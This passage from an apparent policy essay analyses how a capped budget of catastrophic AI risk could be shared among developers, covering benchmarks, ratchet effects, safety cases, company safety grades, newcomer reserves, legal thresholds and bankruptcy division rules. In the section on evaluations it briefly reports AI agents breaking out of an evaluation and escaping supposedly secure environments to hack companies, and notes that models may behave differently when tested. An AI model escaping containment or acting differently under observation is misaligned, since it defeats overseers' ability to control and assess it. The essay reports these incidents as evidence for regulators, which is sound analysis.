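A regulator could instead give a bonus for a better record. Suppose it withholds 20 units from the grandfathered shares and awards them each year to the developer that has most reduced its risk per user. If B wins, B holds 46.7 units, A holds 40, and C holds 13.3. The total stays at 100, but the regulator has to measure improvement accurately enough to pick a winner.

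Under a benchmark, the regulator sets a standard level of risk per unit of activity and multiplies it by each developer's activity to get that developer's share. Developers with the same activity get the same share, but the safer ones can do more before using it up.

### Europe's benchmark for factories

The European Union has used benchmarks since 2013 to give free emissions allowances to industry. For each of about 50 products, officials set the benchmark by averaging the emissions per tonne of output of the most efficient tenth of plants. They then multiplied the benchmark by each plant's past output. For grey cement clinker, the main ingredient of cement, the benchmark until 2020 was 0.766 allowances per tonne.

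A plant that makes a million tonnes of clinker a year receives 766,000 allowances before any general reduction, however much it emits. It must buy 84,000 more if it emits 850,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but can sell 66,000 if it emits 700,000 tonnes. Free allocation by past emissions would have given a dirtier plant more allowances. When the benchmarked amounts added up to more than the EU had reserved for industry, the EU reduced them all by the same percentage.

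In the worked case, a benchmark of 5 units per 100 million users would use exactly 100 units. A would receive 50, B 30, C 17.5 and D 2.5, the same as if shares were proportional to number of users. B currently creates 10 units of risk per 100 million users, so its 30 units cover only half of its 600 million users. If B halved its risk per user, its 30 units would cover them all.

The benchmark's usefulness depends on its measure of activity. Users are a less uniform measure than tonnes of clinker, because one user may create far more risk than another. Europe also had many cement plants to compare. With only four developers, the "most efficient tenth" would be whichever one seemed safest, and that developer would tighten its own benchmark whenever it improved.

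### The penalty for improving

Updating shares can penalize a developer for becoming safer. Suppose B halves its risk from 60 units to 30. If its grandfathered share stays fixed at 33.3 units, B has 3.3 to spare. But if the regulator recomputes shares from recent risk, the total has fallen from 180 to 150 and B's share drops to 20 (30/150 × 100). B then has to cut its risk by another third, even though it has done more for safety than anyone else. Of the 13.3 units B loses, A gains 10 and C gains 3.3. At the earlier price of $120 million a unit, the update costs B $1.6 billion a year, on top of what it spent on safety work.

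Economists call this the ratchet effect. Soviet planners tended to raise a factory's target after it beat the previous one, so managers learned to hold back. The economist Martin Weitzman modelled the problem in 1980. If planners add a fraction λ of any extra output to the next target, and the manager discounts future rewards at a yearly rate r, the manager's incentive to produce more shrinks to

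r / (r + λ)

of what it would be with a fixed target. With a discount rate of 10 percent and full updating (λ = 1), only 9 percent of the incentive remains. If planners add only a fifth of the extra output, a third remains.

Fixing shares for several years restores much of the incentive. British regulators have long capped utility prices for about five years at a time, letting companies keep the savings they make before the next review. A company that discovers a saving in the fifth year therefore has reason to delay it until after the review. The water regulator for England and Wales responded by letting companies keep some savings for five years after making them. Similarly, B could keep its 33.3 units for five years after its cut, whenever the next update fell.

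Another solution is to judge each developer against the others, which the economist Andrei Shleifer called yardstick competition in 1985. B's benchmark would come from A and C, which together created 120 units for 1,350 million users, or 8.9 per 100 million, and B could do nothing to lower it. C's benchmark would come from A and B, so B's improvement would cut it from 9.4 to 7.5 and put pressure on C to improve too. This works best with many similar companies. Three incumbents could more easily agree to improve slowly, and one of them may have riskier customers through no fault of its own.

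### What a clean record proves

These schemes assume that a regulator can tell when B's risk falls from 60 units to 30. Years without a catastrophe provide almost no evidence of that. If a model has probability p of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of none in n independent model-years (a model-year is one model running for one year) is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the risk at which a clean record of that length would occur only 5 percent of the time:

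p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Model-years without a catastrophe | Upper bound on annual risk | In units |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

After ten clean model-years, the upper bound on the risk is still about 26 percent a year. The risk is probably much lower, but the record cannot rule out one that high. It takes about 30,000 clean model-years to show that a risk is below 1 in 10,000, and about 100,000 to show that B is below 30 units.

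A better initial estimate doesn't help much. Suppose a regulator thinks B's annual risk is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. After ten years without a catastrophe, the probability of the lower figure rises from 50 percent to 50.2 percent.

B cannot speed this up by running 30,000 copies of one model for a year, because every copy would share the model's flaws. Developers also replace their models often, and last year's model behaving well is weak evidence about how a more capable successor will behave. If the catastrophe is extinction, anyone able to check a developer's record will find no catastrophe in it. A bonus for avoiding catastrophe would therefore treat all surviving developers alike, however reckless some of them had been.

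### Evidence that does not require a disaster

Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have the same problem, and one of their answers is the safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The developer states an objective, argues that the system meets it, supplies the evidence and specifies the conditions under which the argument holds. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them. In one illustrative sketch, the annual chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be below one in 10 million. That limit is a tenth of a unit, and it applies to a far smaller disaster than the one in the worked case.

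The argument in the sketch is that the model is too weak to cause serious harm even if it tries, with an allowance for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt and equip it. More capable models will need a different argument, such as that safeguards work or that the model will not use its dangerous abilities. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of such systems. They also cite critics who say that safety cases create false assurance, since an adequate one is very hard to write or review. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence on whether they are.

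A safety case is better suited to deciding whether a developer may proceed than to deciding whether it should get a larger share of the risk budget. A developer can use one to argue that its risk is below 30 units without establishing whether the figure is 28 or 3.

Evaluations can provide estimates of failure rates much sooner than waiting for disasters would. If testers try 30,000 independent ways to get past a safeguard and all fail, the same arithmetic puts the safeguard's failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for attempts of that kind. But real attackers may try something the testers never thought of, and a model may behave differently in a test than in real use. METR found in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that broke out of an evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluators were scoring it.

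That breakout can also count as a near miss, an incident that could have been much worse. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so a regulator can count them, but converting the count into risk is difficult. Ten near misses a year at one developer would account for 100 units, the entire budget, if one in 100,000 became a catastrophe, but only 10 units if one in a million did, and no data exist to choose between those rates.

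Counting near misses against a developer would also encourage it to hide them. To avoid this problem in American aviation, pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and those who report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group, commissioned an incident reporting system for AI in October 2026. A risk regulator could take units only from developers that concealed an incident, but it would need someone inside each company who could discover the concealment.

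Some evaluators now have that kind of access. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR staff had access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House group has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

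Embedded evaluators can check whether a company does what it claims, which outsiders could seldom do before, but they still have no method for converting their observations into units of risk. They would also find it harder to stay independent if shares depended on their findings. An auditor whose report could reduce its client's share by ten units, worth $1.2 billion a year, has reason to worry that the client won't hire it again. A regulator could avoid this by choosing the auditors itself and paying them from a levy on all developers.

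### Grading the companies

Outside groups already grade developers on safety, and a regulator might base shares on those grades. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the study that found such low scores for defining risk tolerance. They did most of this work at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

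Most of the companies kept wide discretion over important decisions, using phrases such as "may consider" for actions like pausing development. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. A company that adopted the industry's best existing practice on every criterion would score 51 percent, so frameworks much better than the current ones were already feasible.

Shares based on these scores would mostly reward companies for writing good documents. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a commitment was present, and they warn that written commitments may not reflect practice. A company at the median could nearly triple its score by copying its rivals' best paragraphs. Breaking those commitments could bring a fine of up to $1 million under a California law that penalizes companies for violating their own frameworks, but one extra unit would be worth $120 million a year.

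The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, also considers companies' conduct. Seven independent experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public evidence and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems, the highest grade was a D+.

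If the nine companies divided 100 units in proportion to their overall scores, Anthropic would receive 23 and Mistral 3. The three highest scorers would together receive 61. These numbers have no clear relation to the probability of catastrophe, because the index also covers privacy, watermarks and military work, and the reviewers chose their own weights. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has difficulty telling poor safety from poor disclosure. A careful but secretive developer would therefore receive fewer units than an equally careful one that published more. That may be a reasonable incentive, since the public has good reason to want disclosure.

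The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached certain danger thresholds. If a regulator had granted a developer several years of units because of such a pledge, it would need to be able to take those units back.

Numerical safety limits improve on verbal ones only if they measure the right thing. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of company frameworks describes two numerical limits that xAI set itself in August 2025. Its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. Neither limit was tied to a specific way a catastrophe might happen, so an auditor could confirm that xAI had met both without learning how much risk it created.

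### OpenAI's proposed thresholds

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that the whole industry adopt a version of permission to proceed. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. In a statement quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety and people's own abilities grew.

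OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at each of N places in a text, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower scores are better. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ".

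Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. The proposal does specify that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) was harsher. His commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, which has the same title as the post, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

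Downes is right about the current text, since a limit without a number or an enforcer won't stop anyone. But perplexity could supply the number. An inspector with a model and a secret set of new texts could measure it in hours, whereas nobody can measure units of risk. But perplexity reflects only capability. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in danger if one had better tools, weaker safeguards or special training in hacking. Developers would also have to agree on how to compare models that divide text into different pieces.

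Three bills in the US Congress would create an enforcer, a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model is released. These bills would apply American law, so developers abroad might escape them. They also would not determine which developer must give way if ten pass every test but their combined risk is still too high.

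A capability threshold, like a pause that binds only the leader, would let D catch up while A proved its safeguards. D would then have to prove its own, which could take longer if A kept its methods secret. OpenAI presents the proposal as a set of shared safety standards. Requiring A to share its safety methods with D would make them more useful but would reduce A's advantage.

### Buying better evidence

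Rich companies can afford more persuasive proof of safety. Suppose a thorough safety case costs $200 million. That is about 3 percent of the annual value of A's 50 units ($6 billion), but about 17 percent of the annual value of D's 10 units ($1.2 billion). A can also reuse much of the work for its next model.

The difference matters most if the regulator counts the highest risk that the evidence allows. Suppose A and D each create 10 units of risk, but A's tests show that its risk is below 15 while D's show only that it is below 40. The regulator then counts D's risk as 40 units, even though D is no more dangerous than A. This would disadvantage new developers most, because they have no track record to use as evidence.

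Some of this advantage is fair. A may spend its money on better security as well as better paperwork, and the inhabitants of Z benefit from the security whoever pays for it. Money can also buy only so much while the science is so immature. No developer can buy 30,000 years of experience, and a longer report may not reflect any more knowledge. The regulator could still reduce the advantage by paying for a standard set of tests for every developer and requiring companies to publish their safety methods. Sharing these methods would be worthwhile even if it didn't reduce the advantage, because it could help D avoid mistakes that would kill A's customers.

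### When safety pays for more risk

A developer with a fixed share can do more if it becomes safer. With a share of 33.3 units and a risk of 10 units per 100 million users, B can serve 333 million people. If it halves its risk per user, it can serve 667 million and still create 33.3 units of risk. Permission to proceed, by contrast, does not limit total risk. If safeguards halve the risk of each model and developers then run three times as many models, the total risk rises by half.

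Even with a ceiling, total risk rises if the safety gain is smaller than the regulator thinks. Suppose B has cut its risk from 10 units per 100 million users to only 7.5. When it serves 667 million people, it creates 50 units of risk instead of the 33.3 the regulator expected.

Errors in estimating developers' risk can raise the total even when overestimates and underestimates are equally likely. Suppose two developers are each allotted 20 units of risk, and both truly create 10 units per 100 million users. The regulator estimates 5 for the first and 20 for the second, each wrong by a factor of two. The first can then serve 400 million people, which creates 40 units of real risk, and the second can serve 100 million, which creates 10. Together they create 50 units, although they were allotted only 40. Rewarding apparent safety shifts activity towards developers whose risk the regulator has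 underestimated, so auditors should look most closely at those with the best results.

A compromise is to let developers reuse only part of what they save. When B halves its risk per user, it needs 16.7 fewer units to serve its 333 million users. The regulator could let B keep half of these and retire the rest, leaving B with 25 units. B could then serve 500 million people, 50% more than before, and the world's total would fall by 8.3 units. The retired units would be worth $1 billion a year to B, so if the regulator retired too many, B might no longer bother to improve.

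## What should be held back for new developers and late-developing states?

A newcomer has no past activity, few users and little evidence of its safety, so most ways of dividing the budget give it almost nothing. A regulator can correct for this with a set-aside, a part of the budget reserved for newcomers. In the earlier example, setting aside the 10 units that D wants and grandfathering the rest leaves A with 45 units, B with 30 and C with 15. At the earlier price of $120 million a unit, the set-aside costs A $600 million a year, B $400 million and C $200 million.

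### Designing the reserve

| Units withheld | A | B | C | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 0 |
| 10 | 45 | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| 20 | 40 | 26.7 | 13.3 | 20 |
| 30 | 35 | 23.3 | 11.7 | 30 |

The right size for the reserve depends on the smallest share that would be useful to a newcomer. If frontier work carries a minimum risk of 20 units, a reserve of 10 is too small for any newcomer, and a reserve of 30 is enough for only one.

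A reserve also runs out. Once D has its 10 units, nothing is left for a fifth developer. The regulator could refill the reserve at each review by taking 10 percent from every holder, which would leave A with 50 × 0.9ⁿ units after n rounds. A would fall below half its original share in the seventh round, after about seven years with yearly reviews or more than thirty with five-yearly reviews, so the timetable matters as much as the percentage. D would also drop from 10 units to 9 at the next round unless the regulator protected newcomers until they had grown.

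The regulator has to decide who counts as a newcomer. D qualifies because it created no frontier risk before the rule. By the same test, so would a giant chip maker that has never trained a frontier model, or a company founded by A's former safety staff, who may have more experience than anyone at D. If the reserve is meant to help poorer states, the regulator also needs a test of nationality or wealth.

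Incumbents will try to claim the reserve through subsidiaries, much as they might split themselves to collect more equal shares. A rule against common control would again miss some cases, such as an incumbent that buys 40 percent of a startup and promises to take over the rest later. The regulator could remove most of the motive by reclaiming the units of any newcomer that an incumbent buys. But investors in startups often hope to sell to a larger company, so this would make newcomers harder to finance.

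Giving out units in order of application is simple, but it rewards whoever files first, and they may have hurried their safety case. Choosing by merit gives officials more discretion and gives incumbents something to lobby over. A reasonable compromise is to collect applications for several months, reject those that fail a safety standard and draw lots among the rest.

In some years there may be no qualified applicant. If the regulator returns unused units to the incumbents, A, B and C share $1.2 billion for every year they keep newcomers out. If it carries them over instead, five idle years would raise the sixth year's budget to 150 units, which would exceed the annual ceiling even though the six-year total would be no higher than planned. Letting unused units lapse avoids both problems and lowers risk by 10 units in each idle year.

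### Factories and airlines

The European carbon market has set aside allowances for new entrants since it opened in 2005, and at first each country ran its own reserve. Germany gave a new coal-fired power station allowances for up to 750 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour and a new gas-fired one allowances for as little as 365, so companies received more allowances for building the dirtier plant. An AI reserve would repeat this mistake if it gave more of the risk budget to newcomers with more dangerous projects.

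From 2013 the EU held back 5 percent of all allowances, about 780 million, and gave them out first come, first served. New factories received allowances by the same benchmarks as existing ones. Incumbents could also draw on the reserve, because existing factories that expanded their capacity by a tenth or more counted as new entrants. The EU spent 300 million of the allowances on carbon capture and renewable energy, and by 2020 new and expanding plants had claimed well under half of the rest. The reserve saved entrants money, so they paid no more than their rivals for the right to emit, but they could have opened without it by buying allowances on the market. If shares of risk cannot be traded, D depends far more on its reserve.

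Airports are closer to that case, because a crowded runway has no room for another flight. Under EU rules, an airline keeps a series of take-off and landing slots for the next corresponding season if it uses them at least 80 percent of the time. Slots that nobody keeps go into a pool, and newcomers have priority for half of it. To count as a newcomer, an airline must generally end up with fewer than five slots a day at the airport, enough for two return flights. It cannot transfer slots it received as a newcomer until two corresponding seasons have passed.

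Newcomers have gained little from this priority at the busiest airports, where the pool contains few good slots because incumbents rarely give any up. If an airport has 1,000 daily slots and 2 percent return to the pool, newcomers have priority for 10 of those 20. An airline also loses its priority just as it becomes large enough to compete seriously with the dominant carrier, which is why the European Commission proposed widening the definition of a newcomer in 2011. At Heathrow, the parent company of British Airways holds about half the slots, and Oman Air reportedly paid $75 million for one daily pair in 2016.

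A reserve made of leftovers is therefore much weaker than one that the regulator withholds at the start. The 80 percent rule also encourages needless activity, and airlines have flown nearly empty planes to keep their slots. Europe created a similar incentive when it took allowances from closed plants.

### The seabed and the ozone layer

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea reserves part of the international seabed for late-developing states. A state or company that wants to explore for metal-bearing nodules must offer an area big enough for two mines, divided into two parts of equal estimated value, and hand over its survey data. The International Seabed Authority then keeps one part for developing states or for the Enterprise, its own planned mining company. The applicant doesn't know which part it will get, so it has good reason to divide the area fairly.

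Units of risk are all alike, so nobody needs to divide them this way. The survey data are the more useful precedent for AI, because a regulator could likewise require A to share safety methods as a condition of receiving its own allocation.

Developing states have received exploration contracts in the reserved areas, but by the end of 2025 nobody had mined the international seabed commercially. It is also unclear who benefits from the contracts. Nauru and Tonga sponsor subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, which brings the money and expertise. In 2025 the firm's American subsidiary asked the United States, which has never joined the convention, for permission to mine outside the Authority's system. China qualified for a reserved area as a developing state, despite its established mining industry. An international tribunal ruled in 2011 that rich and poor sponsoring states generally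 have the same duties of supervision, partly to discourage companies from seeking lenient sponsors. A regulator should likewise hold D to the same safety standards as A, or A may move its riskiest work to Z.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, let developing countries delay their obligations by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person. After later amendments, rich countries had to end most use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Rich countries also agreed in 1990 to pay the extra costs of switching, and their fund has provided more than $4 billion. China and India, which had stayed out, joined soon afterwards.

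Latecomers gained most clearly under the Montreal Protocol. They could keep making cheap refrigerators while substitutes became available, and others paid for much of the change. But China became the world's largest CFC producer during the grace period, and smugglers carried CFCs into countries that had already banned them. Chinese HFC makers began racing to raise their production baselines under the treaty's later Kigali Amendment, which also gave developing countries a later timetable.

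A grace period works less well for AI. The ozone layer could absorb some extra CFCs and recover, whereas a single accident at D could be the catastrophe. Exempting D from the ceiling for ten years would also add its risk to the 100 units. The fund is easier to copy because it helped latecomers without requiring them to cause more damage.

### Size thresholds as an unstated reserve

American AI laws contain something like a reserve for small developers. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall only on those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments. Smaller developers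 above the computing threshold must still publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents.

Under the statute, an affiliate is anyone who controls a developer, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. A's subsidiary would therefore count as large from its first day. The 40 percent stake described earlier would count only if it amounted to control, and the definition sets no percentage for control.

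SB 53's findings include arguments for and against exempting smaller companies. Legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but they also found that such companies might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and need further legislation. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opposition, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust definitions by regulation.

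New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally defined large developers as those that spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million on computing in total. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended Act uses the same $500 million revenue test as California, which also counts affiliates' revenue. A laboratory that raises $2 billion, spends most of it on computing and sells nothing would have counted as a large developer under the original test. It would escape the heaviest duties under the new one, although it could be as dangerous as a company with a billion customers.

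The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that regulation might instead apply to companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing, which would cover a laboratory with no sales.

Whatever the measure, these thresholds exempt small developers from duties without limiting the total risk they create. Twenty exempt developers creating 2 units of risk each would use 40 units uncounted. Under a risk budget, the regulator would have to estimate the total risk from exempt developers and subtract it from the 100 units before dividing the rest.

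### The dispute over 10²⁵ operations

In October 2026, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), the bill would override most state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Safety advocates thought the draft too weak. David Sacks attacked it as too broad because it set the frontier-model threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

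Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the threshold is about a hundredth of the 10²⁷ operations of leading models, and that rich laboratories can afford compliance more easily than small ones.

Anthropic's position is narrower than the computing threshold alone suggests. The policy framework it published in June (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers that pass 10²⁵ operations and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A startup that passes the computing threshold but earns $50 million and spends $200 million would be exempt. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft bill translates the framework's ideas into legislative language, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic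 Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If the bill included the framework's financial test, it would cover startups only after they had grown large.

Anthropic also defended exemptions when it endorsed SB 53, arguing that startups and smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup" with $500 million in annual revenue. WIRED countered that a handful of promising startups arguably could reach that figure, now that a competitive frontier model costs billions.

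The two sides also mean different things by the frontier. Sacks measures a model against the current leaders, so his threshold would rise as they advance. Anthropic's framework concerns danger, and it says that the computing needed to train a dangerous model may fall, in which case a capability threshold might work better. A risk budget needs Anthropic's meaning, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous when other companies build more capable ones, although better defences might make it less so. Even a threshold of 10²⁵ operations may be too high by that standard, since DeepSeek trained R1 with less than half as many.

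Sacks's point about cost survives all this, but publicly funded safety tests would answer much of it without leaving small developers' models untested.

### Does another developer add danger?

If the ceiling holds, giving 10 units to D does not raise total risk, because A, B and C have 10 fewer. The case against newcomers therefore needs another basis, and one possibility is that D would use the units less well. D wants 10 units to serve 50 million people, whereas A, B and C could serve about 108 million with the same units at their past rates.

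Inexperience is a bigger worry, because the regulator may underestimate the risk it adds. If D's 10 units are really 30, the world's total is 120. Each additional developer also means another set of model weights to guard and more managers who must be trusted. Suppose every developer has an independent 5 percent chance of being reckless enough to evade inspection. The chance that at least one is that reckless is 19 percent with four developers, 23 percent with five and 40 percent with ten. These figures are invented, but it is hard to dispute that the risk rises with the number of developers, which supports a small reserve with strict entry tests over a large one.

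Competition is a weaker argument for newcomers here than in an ordinary market, where a new firm lowers prices partly by adding to supply. D can serve more people only with units of the risk budget that others give up. It would help customers more by finding a way to serve them at less risk, which incumbents might have missed or had little reason to look for. A reserve also limits what incumbents can demand from customers who would otherwise have no alternative.

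Equal opportunity supports giving D a chance to compete, but it does not entitle D to endanger people. Legitimacy seems to be the best reason for a reserve, because states that are now behind would have a reason to sign that grandfathering alone does not give them. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol after rich countries offered money as well as extra time to comply, which suggests that the terms for latecomers can decide whether an agreement becomes global.

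### Access instead of a share

Z can get much of what it wants from AI without a frontier developer of its own. A bargain like the NPT's would offer it cheap access to models, and its government could also take part of the gains in money. If the incumbents kept D's 10 units and paid the earlier price, Z would receive $1.2 billion a year. Z has 6.2 billion people, so that is 19 cents per person, or enough for 5 million subscriptions at $20 a month. A payment based on the value of so small a reserve cannot provide access for everyone, so the incumbents would have to fund free or cheap access from their wider profits.

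Governments at the United Nations have long discussed this kind of help as capacity-building, which covers training, data and computing power. The General Assembly endorsed it for AI in a resolution that China proposed in 2024. In a *Statement* (2026) written for the Future of Life Institute during the Assembly's opening week in September, Aguirre welcomed leaders' calls for "pacing, coordination, and capacity-building" but wanted more practical action. Aguirre asked every country to license AI systems and shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements. Z could use that power without holding any units, since A would not want to lose a market of 6.2 billion people.

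Capacity-building may only postpone the question of shares. A state that trains engineers and builds data centres gains most of what it needs to start a frontier developer, and may then ask for units. Z could also protect its access by holding the 10 units and leasing them to A one year at a time in return for that access. If A cut off Z's hospitals, Z could refuse to renew the lease or give the units to D. The lease would not protect Z if State X ordered the cut-off and was willing to let A lose the units.

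## What do formal rules for dividing too little among many claimants recommend?

A bankrupt company owes more than it has, so no division of its assets can pay every creditor in full. Economists call this a claims problem, in which an amount B must be divided among claimants whose claims c₁, c₂ and so on add up to more than B. The four developers in the worked case also have a claims problem, because they ask for 100, 60, 30 and 10 units, or 200 in total, from a budget of 100.

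A formal division rule uses only the claims and the amount to be divided. How many people a developer serves, how safe it is and what it did last year affect its share only if someone builds them into the claims. Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, traces the formal study of such rules to a 1982 paper by Barry O'Neill. Under the standard definition, each share must be between zero and the claimant's full claim, and the shares must add up to the whole amount.

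### Four rules

Proportional division, the most common rule in practice, works like grandfathering but uses claims instead of past risk:

sᵢ = (cᵢ / Σcⱼ) × B

With 100 units and claims of 200, every developer gets half its claim.

Constrained equal awards gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than it claimed:

sᵢ = min(cᵢ, α)

Here α is the level at which the shares add up to the budget B. One can find α by raising all four shares equally from zero. When each developer has 10 units, D has its whole claim and receives no more. The remaining 60 units go equally to developers A, B and C, bringing each to 30.

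Constrained equal losses makes everyone give up the same amount, except that nobody loses more than its claim:

sᵢ = max(0, cᵢ − β)

The claims exceed the budget by 100 units, or 25 for each developer, but D has only 10 to lose. The other three must therefore lose 30 each, so A gets 70, B gets 30 and C gets nothing.

The fourth rule comes from the Babylonian Talmud, a compendium of Jewish law about 1,800 years old. In one passage, a man dies owing his three wives 100, 200 and 300. If he leaves 100, each wife gets 33⅓. If he leaves 200, they get 50, 75 and 75, and if he leaves 300, they get 50, 100 and 150. The first division looks equal and the last looks proportional, and for centuries nobody could find a convincing rule that produced all three.

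The mathematicians Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler solved the puzzle in the 1980s, as Schecter (2012) explains in *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors*. They started from another passage, in which one person claims all of a garment and another claims half. The second person concedes half the garment, so they split the other half equally, and the first gets three-quarters and the second one-quarter. Aumann and Maschler proved that any estate has exactly one division that follows this reasoning for every pair of creditors. When the estate is 200, for example, the first two wives receive 125 between them. The first claims only 100, so she concedes 25 to the second. They split the other 100 equally and end up with 50 and 75, as in the Talmud.

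In formulas, the Talmud rule is

sᵢ = min(cᵢ/2, α) if B is at most half of all claims

sᵢ = cᵢ − min(cᵢ/2, β) if B is more than half

Marek Kaminski, a political scientist, modeled the rule as a set of connected glasses. Each claimant's glass holds exactly its claim, half in a lower chamber and half in an upper one, with a thin stem between them. The glasses are equally tall and a tube connects them at the base, so liquid rises to the same level in all of them. When the liquid equals half of all claims, every lower chamber is full and every upper one is empty. Proportional division also gives each claimant half its claim at that point, so the two rules agree when the budget is 100 units.

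They disagree at other ceilings:

| Budget | Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Proportional | 30 | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| 60 | Equal awards | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 10 |
| 60 | Equal losses | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | Talmud | 20 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 100 | Proportional | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| 100 | Equal awards | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 100 | Equal losses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | Talmud | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
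| 150 | Proportional | 75 | 45 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| 150 | Equal awards | 55 | 55 | 30 | 10 |
| 150 | Equal losses | 86.7 | 46.7 | 16.7 | 0 |
| 150 | Talmud | 85 | 45 | 15 | 5 |

Under the Talmud rule, the half-claims of A, B, C and D are 50, 30, 15 and 5 units. If 60 units are available, C and D receive their half-claims, and A and B split the remaining 40 equally. If 150 units are available, the developers must together give up 50. C and D lose half their claims, 15 and 5 units, and A and B lose 15 each.

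The equal-losses rule entrenches incumbents most. It gives State X the whole budget at 100 units, and D gets nothing unless the budget exceeds 160. The equal-awards rule favors D most, giving it all it asked for at each of these ceilings. The Talmud rule divides the budget more equally as the ceiling falls, until at 20 units all four developers get 5 each, whereas equal losses would give all 20 to A. The choice of rule could therefore affect who supports a stricter ceiling.

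None of the four rules includes a test of whether a share is large enough to use. If frontier work carries a minimum risk of 20 units and the ceiling is 60, equal awards gives every claimant too little to operate, while the Talmud rule gives A and B just enough.

### What each rule guarantees

Economists usually choose between these rules by means of axioms, general principles that a rule either satisfies or violates.

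| Principle | Proportional | Equal awards | Equal losses | Talmud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal claims get equal shares | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
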